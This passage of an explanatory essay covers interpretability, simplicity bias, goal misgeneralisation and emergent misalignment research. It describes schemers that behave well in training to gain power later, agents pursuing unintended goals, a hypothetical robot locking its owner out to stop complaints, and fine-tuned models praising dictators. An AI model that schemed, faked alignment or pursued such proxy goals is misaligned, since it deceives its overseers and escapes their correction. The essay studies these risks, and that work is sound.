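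Another approach is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a short list of readable features. This loses a lot of information that matters to the model's performance. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with the rewritten version typically made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, and perhaps less than a hundredth, of the computing power.

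Two leading interpretability teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to explain networks fully by dividing them into readable components. A complete account proved difficult to produce, and tools that translate activations into text worked better. Anthropic now uses such tools in its monitoring, though not as a main line of defence.

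This is evidence that complete explanations are hard to find with current methods, not proof that none exist. The pseudorandom vault door has a short rule that no known method can find from its behaviour. Researchers can inspect a network's weights, which makes their task easier than the robot's, but they may still be dividing the network into the wrong parts. Lindsey also mentions other causes of the change at Anthropic, including the need to investigate recent misbehaviour by AI systems and the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing down their reasoning. These would be good reasons to work on partial explanations even if a complete one were possible.

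### Evidence from large language models

Some recent research suggests that large networks are easier to interpret than results on small ones implied. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons, the units in a network's layers, are understandable even in models with trillions of weights. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In one older image-recognition network, the share of last-layer neurons that made sense rose from almost none to at least 99% after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

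*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with measurements from a language model with 35 billion weights. At each token, the model activates some of its specialised groups of neurons. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those groups raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. The paper also reports that short descriptions can predict when individual neurons will respond.

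These findings do not directly contradict the taxi results. Beckmann and colleagues studied directions that combine many activations, whereas Tigges and colleagues studied single neurons inside a layer. The taxi network also had to distinguish thousands of intersections within one narrow subject, which may encourage more overlap than ordinary language does. But the evidence for interference in the taxi network is causal, because the researchers reduced errors by changing the signals. Anyone arguing that superposition is unimportant in general would have to explain that result.

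Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a language model's output instead of what makes them respond. One neuron in an eight-billion-weight model seemed to respond to two unrelated subjects, but it added the name "John" both times, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

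Being able to describe a network's parts does not make a description of the whole network short. The eight-billion-weight model has about 460,000 neurons, so describing each one in 20 words would take more than nine million words, without explaining how the neurons work together. Larger models also have more activity to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a study of 23 open language models, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each token to limit the rise in its error to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

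People often need only a partial account of a model's computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that reads out the concepts a language model is representing partway through its calculations. People can use it to see an intermediate step in the model's reasoning without knowing how the model produced it. Such a tool could reveal that a model is representing a subject that doesn't appear in its output, but the readout may omit something important.

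The taxi and Othello results apply only partly to large language models. They show that a transformer can learn an accurate world model from sequences alone, and that its behaviour can make that model look less accurate than it is. They don't show how often this happens when training covers most of human writing. Broader training should favour shared variables if Zhang and colleagues are right, but it also gives a network far more facts and special cases to store. A street map gives researchers a complete list of the true states to compare with a network's activations, but they usually have no such list for a language model.

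A good model also helps an agent only if the agent uses it correctly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that could try out actions in an exact copy of a game or robot environment before acting. Most did slightly worse on average with this option, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some rarely used the simulator, and others misread its predictions. These models are now several generations old, and the simulator was outside the network, so the experiment provides little evidence about internal models in current systems. But the taxi network had the same difficulty with a map it had learned itself, sometimes applying accurate knowledge of the streets to the wrong intersection.

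## Which rule and which goal a network learns when several fit

More than one rule usually fits the training data, and more than one goal usually fits an agent's training. The candidates match on everything the network has seen but differ elsewhere. Two-part description length predicts quite well which rule a small network will learn, but it is much less clear whether it also predicts which goal a large network will learn.

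### Shortcuts and the amount of data

Suppose the robot has to learn from photographs whether a door is locked. In 95% of its training photographs, locked doors have red handles and unlocked doors have blue ones. The rule "red means locked" takes 10 bits to state. A rule that recognises the position of the bolt takes 1,010 bits and is always right. The handle rule is a shortcut, because it will fail in any building where the handles are coloured differently.

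Correcting a rule that is wrong 5% of the time takes about 0.286 bits per photograph, the entropy of an event with that probability. For N photographs, the total is therefore 10 + 0.286N bits with the handle rule and 1,010 bits with the bolt rule. The bolt rule takes fewer bits after about 3,500 photographs, and that threshold would be higher if the handle rule were more accurate.

| Photographs the handle rule gets right | Bits per photograph to correct it | Photographs needed before the bolt rule is cheaper |
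|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.722 | 1,400 |
| 95% | 0.286 | 3,500 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12,400 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 88,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

More photographs help only if the handle rule and the bolt rule give different answers for some of them. If every locked door has a red handle, both rules fit perfectly, and the handle rule stays 1,000 bits shorter however many photographs the robot sees. If someone repainted 2% of the handles at random, the handle rule would be wrong about 1% of the time, and the bolt rule would give the shorter total description after about 12,400 photographs.

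More data can also do harm. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong because one inspector labels every door backwards, and he initials his photographs. A 5,010-bit rule that uses both the bolt and the initials matches every label, including the wrong ones. If the handle rule is right for 95% of the doors, as before, the bolt rule gives the shortest description of the data from about 4,100 photographs to about 50,000. Beyond that, the 5,010-bit rule gives the shortest description, and it reproduces the inspector's mistakes.

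Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested both effects on networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour indicated the right answer 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

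In another version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. They also added one of 100 patterns to the edge of each image. Red stood for a high digit with fifty of the patterns and a low digit with the other fifty. A network that memorised the patterns could match every label. The networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns once they had enough data.

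To predict when these switches would happen, Marty and colleagues needed a length for each rule. To estimate these lengths, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and measured the area under the loss curve, much as Finzi and colleagues did to estimate epiplexity. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different noise levels and numbers of patterns. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but the networks changed over gradually because a network can use two features at once.

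This kind of length measures how much data a network needs to learn a rule. By this measure, the parity of many bits is very long, although it takes one line to state. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each rule separately predicts which one they will use when several compete, but it doesn't show that they prefer short programs. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and every candidate rule used a separate feature, which is rare in real data.

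### Ties between rules and between goals

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues tested what networks learn when two rules fit equally well. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that either half of the image was enough to identify its category. The networks used only the digit. Replacing the digits at random reduced accuracy to about chance, while replacing the vehicles made almost no difference. In other tests, networks kept using a simple feature even when a more complex one was more accurate. The networks may have had too little data to justify the more complex rule. Gradient descent may also be the limitation, because once a simple feature has removed most of the error, little gradient is left for learning a second one.

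Several goals can also fit an agent's training equally well. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level and earns a reward when it reaches a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Its skill at dodging obstacles had carried over to the new levels, but the intended goal had not. They called this goal misgeneralisation.

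"Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had earned the same reward in training, so adding more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished the two goals. Putting the coin in a random place in a few per cent of the training levels largely fixed the problem, as the repainted handles example would suggest.

Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which they gave a language model a few worked dialogues. In each one, an assistant asked for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluated an expression. The dialogues fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". When given an expression with no unknowns, the model still asked a question, such as what the number 6 was.

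These experiments show that an agent can competently pursue something its designers did not intend. They are weaker evidence about description length, because nobody measured the length of either goal's description inside the network. After seeing almost any result, people could find a reason to call the learned goal simpler, as they could here by pointing out that "go right" doesn't require recognising a coin.

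### What a goal costs when the agent already has a world model

The length of a goal depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose the robot controls the heating, and its owner prefers one of 16 temperature settings in each of the 100 rooms, for no discoverable reason. Listing her preferences takes 4 bits per room, or 400 bits in total, and by the counting argument, they probably have no much shorter description.

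Now suppose the robot has learned to predict when she will complain. Its world model must already contain most of those 400 bits. If the model has 1,000 concepts and one of them is "the temperature she likes", then the goal of providing it takes about 10 bits, enough to pick out one concept in a thousand. This is the goal's conditional description length, written K(G | W), where G is the goal and W is the world model. A goal can be long on its own and short given W, because

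K(G) ≤ K(W) + K(G | W) + c,

where c is a small constant. The world model can contain nearly all of the length.

This matters for an old claim in AI safety that human values are complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2000s that no simple principle captures what people care about, and that a powerful AI with a simplified version of human values could produce a terrible future. Human values plausibly do require a long description, since they seem to include many details that evolution and history could have settled differently. But a system trained to predict human writing has to learn many of those details anyway, so its designers don't have to write them all down, and training doesn't have to store a second copy to make them a goal.

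Yudkowsky has since stressed that he always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty is making the AI act on them. Conditional length supports this point, because training may not select a pointer to human values even if the pointer is short. The robot's model also has a concept of the owner pressing the complaint button, so "Keep her from pressing the button" takes about 10 bits too, and the robot could achieve it by locking her out of the room with the button. The world model likewise shortens the description of any other goal that mentions things in it.

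The discount also depends on the order in which the robot learns things. Before it can predict complaints, "keep every room at 20 degrees" may be the best short goal. If early training establishes that goal, the robot could later learn exactly what its owner likes without making that its goal. A concept that works well enough for prediction may also be a poor goal. The robot's idea of what she likes could be accurate for ordinary temperatures but badly wrong for 45 degrees, which it has never had reason to consider.

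### The argument that simplicity favours unintended goals

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has used description length to argue that training could produce schemers, which are AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. The argument has four premises.

1. Among models that do equally well in training, training favours simpler ones.
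2. Capable models share roughly the same world model and planning method, so their lengths differ only because of their goals.
3. A model with almost any long-term goal would do well in training, because it would realise that good behaviour now helps it achieve the goal later.
4. The intended goal is one particular goal, and some of the many others are simpler.

If all four are true, training will tend to produce a model with an unintended goal.

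The premise about training needs a definition of "simpler". Hubinger measures simplicity by how long the network's algorithm would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python. Carlsmith objects that this length depends on the choice of language, and prefers to count the weights a network uses for the algorithm. He finds this version more convincing because it gives a reason for the bias: a network that uses fewer weights for one job has more left for others, which should improve its performance.

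But the savings may be tiny. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion weights that uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or about a million weights per concept. A schemer whose goal needed only one weight would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. The saving can come only from the extra weights needed to turn a known concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to identify any one of them. At one weight per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 weights, or one part in twenty billion.

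It isn't obvious that a network needs fewer bits to point to some concepts than to others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts in which pleasure comes 15th and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, comes 125,355th. Writing those numbers takes about 4 and 17 bits, respectively. But a network may not store its concepts in anything like a list, and there may be no reason for the simplest concepts to be the easiest to turn into goals.

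Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on how the bias toward simplicity works. If simplicity matters only because it frees up weights, 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But Mingard and colleagues' small random networks roughly followed a different law, in which a function's probability halves with each extra bit. Under that law, a goal that was 50 bits shorter would be 2^50, or about 10^15, times as likely, however large the model was. Nobody has shown that this law applies to pointers inside a trained language model, though, and a slightly different constant from the one in the small networks would change the odds enormously.

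The premise that only goals differ is also doubtful. A schemer has to work out when to behave well and when it is safe to stop. This reasoning may take up weights that an honest model doesn't need, and it could easily take up more than 50.

If training selected very strongly for simple goals, we would expect some odd results. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect gold coins ends up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, just because hydrogen is the simplest thing in its world model. He doubts this would happen and expects a model's goals to have something to do with its training. One could reply that concepts which matter in training become easier to turn into goals, but this would also favour the intended goal, which matters in training more than most.

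If training selects strongly enough for simplicity to keep replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal isn't already the simplest can't protect it by behaving well. That also gives the model less reason to scheme. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

### Counting goals instead of measuring them

If every pointer is about equally long, simplicity doesn't favour any particular goal. The argument then has to rely on the claim that far more goals would motivate scheming than would not, which makes a schemer the more likely result. The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives another argument of this form: a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast range of goals, few of which are compatible with human survival, so without a strong reason to expect one of those few, we should expect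 some other goal.

Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. In the example of the vault door with seven lamps, only about one in 220 billion of the rules that fit half of the lamp patterns gets at least 90% of the other half right. Counting rules would therefore lead us to expect a trained network to do badly on new patterns, yet networks often do well when the true rule is simple. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility on a list.

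Defenders of counting arguments reply that each rule should be weighted by how likely training is to find it, and that rules that generalise are then the more likely result. This reply preserves the general method but gives up most of the method's force as an argument against training. It now has to be shown that schemers are still more likely after the weighting, and there is no good estimate of the weights for goals.

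A stronger objection to the comparison with overfitting is that doing well on new photographs shows only that a network learned a rule that works on photographs from the same source. The handle rule also passes that test if handles and bolts always match, and so did the CoinRun agent's habit of running right. A schemer would pass too, since it would behave well on every new example that resembled its training. The fact that neural networks generalise well is therefore good evidence against a bias towards arbitrary rules, but little evidence about which of two simple goals they will learn. Engineers also chose today's network designs partly for how well they generalised on test data, but have no comparable test for what an AI would do once it had the power to act freely.

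Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a goal separate from its behaviour, stored in a slot that training could fill with one goal or another. If they are right, there is no point in counting the goals that could fill the slot or measuring their description length.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models can learn something much broader than their training examples require. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

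Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20% for eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected because the answers were interesting, and 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance. The most informative test was a control in which the users said they needed the insecure code for a security course. The code was nearly the same, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

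At least two rules fit the original examples, "write insecure code" and "be someone who harms the user". The second covers far more situations but isn't necessarily longer, because a model trained on a lot of fiction already has concepts of malicious and reckless people. Pointing to one of those concepts may take fewer bits than specifying bad behaviour in one subject and good behaviour in all the others. The security course gives an innocent reason for the same code, so a malicious character is no longer needed to explain it.

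Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. These models gave coherent answers about 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier models trained on insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), the same group tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well. Ordinary fine-tuning didn't achieve this, but adding a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects did.

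The group found that, for weight changes of the same total size, the general solution fitted the bad medical advice better than the narrow one did. Its fit also deteriorated more slowly when the researchers added random changes. The general solution also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, which suggests that it uses a distinction that was already useful for those predictions. The size of a weight change roughly corresponds to conditional description length, since it measures how far the network has to move from what it already contains.

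In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice several times, raising and lowering the learning rate on different schedules. If a narrow solution were easy to reach, some runs should have produced a model that fitted the data at least as well as the others did but behaved much better on unrelated questions. None did, but they tried only one model and one dataset.

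They also fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from a website where readers vote on answers, and the results complicate the explanation. The most popular answers caused broad misalignment, though less than the most unpopular ones did. Popular chemistry answers show no sign of a malicious author, so part of the effect may be that further training erodes good behaviour.

### Looking for the character inside the network

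Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the broad solution exists before fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-weight model the same answer to read twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. He did this for four unrelated subjects and kept the four main directions of difference for each. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

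Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is strong causal evidence that the broad behaviour in this model relies on something that was there before. But the model without these directions also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so removing them may have prevented it from playing any bad character, instead of separating a broad lesson from a narrow one. Nadaf acknowledges this. He also could not reproduce the original control. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code was for a course.

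### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Where the effect appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before their other behaviour got measurably worse.

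This timing doesn't fit a simple version of the claim that the general solution is easier, since the models mostly learned the narrow task first. The broad change may begin early but be too small to notice. Nadaf found that even the first step of fine-tuning on insecure code made misaligned answers slightly more likely, and that the effect was smaller when the same code was for a course. But fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless conversation had a larger effect than either, so the early signal is hard to interpret.

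Details of the data, such as the length of example answers, also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from answer length. After equalising the lengths, they could make a model misaligned, repair it and make it misaligned again.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a new character. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores of similar prompts and used the layer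 that gave the best result, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. When they told a model to act as an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference.

Li and colleagues also rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. This reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, the directions in activation space that represented misalignment after training on medical advice and after training on financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it behave worse.

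These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every dataset selects the same malicious character. They are easier to reconcile with Nadaf's results if a model has several such characters, or if the shared character explains only part of the behaviour. Nadaf's results suggest the second explanation. When he removed the shared directions from an already misaligned model, only about a third of the misalignment went away.

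Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, divided misalignment into eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and tested eight open models after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase, so a behaviour that rose from 20% of answers to 60% would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for the most affected model and 0.001 for the least affected, perhaps because the fine-tuning method could alter fewer parts of the least affected model's unusual architecture.

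Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but none of their models had more than 70 billion weights. They also used many datasets with stronger effects than insecure code, which on average produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Two models that look equally misaligned can have learned quite different things. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers to the eight questions, the largest difference in any behaviour was typically 0.28.

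### Many tendencies instead of one goal

Training may give a network many tendencies, each active in certain contexts, rather than one compact goal, much as Othello-GPT seems to track the board with many narrow rules. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of this kind, called shard theory, in 2022.

The best small example is another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues examined such a network and concluded that it pursued several goals depending on the context. They found 11 groups of units that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often send the agent elsewhere by changing the activity of these units, but not always, because the agent still tended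 to head for the corner.

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the goal is an input to the policy, so an agent can be good at every goal its users give it and have a detailed world model without having any goal of its own. A language model that follows instructions is closer to such an agent than to one with a single fixed goal.

Description length gives a reason to expect separate tendencies to merge into a single goal as their number grows. Suppose a separate rule for each context takes 50 bits, while a single goal takes 1,000 bits plus 10 for each context to work out what the goal requires there. The single goal is shorter once there are more than 25 contexts, provided that it accounts for the behaviour in all of them. For 200 contexts, it takes 3,000 bits and separate rules take 10,000. If people reward honesty in one context and flattery in another, one goal doesn't account for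 both, and encoding the exceptions takes additional bits.

Emergent misalignment suggests that language models are somewhere between these extremes. Nadaf found that a shared representation of reckless speakers can influence answers on many subjects. But the resulting behaviour still depends on the subject, format and dataset. Researchers could learn more by changing one candidate goal representation in a trained agent and checking how the agent behaves in many unrelated contexts. Changing a compact goal should affect behaviour in all of them, while changing a local tendency should affect it in only a few.
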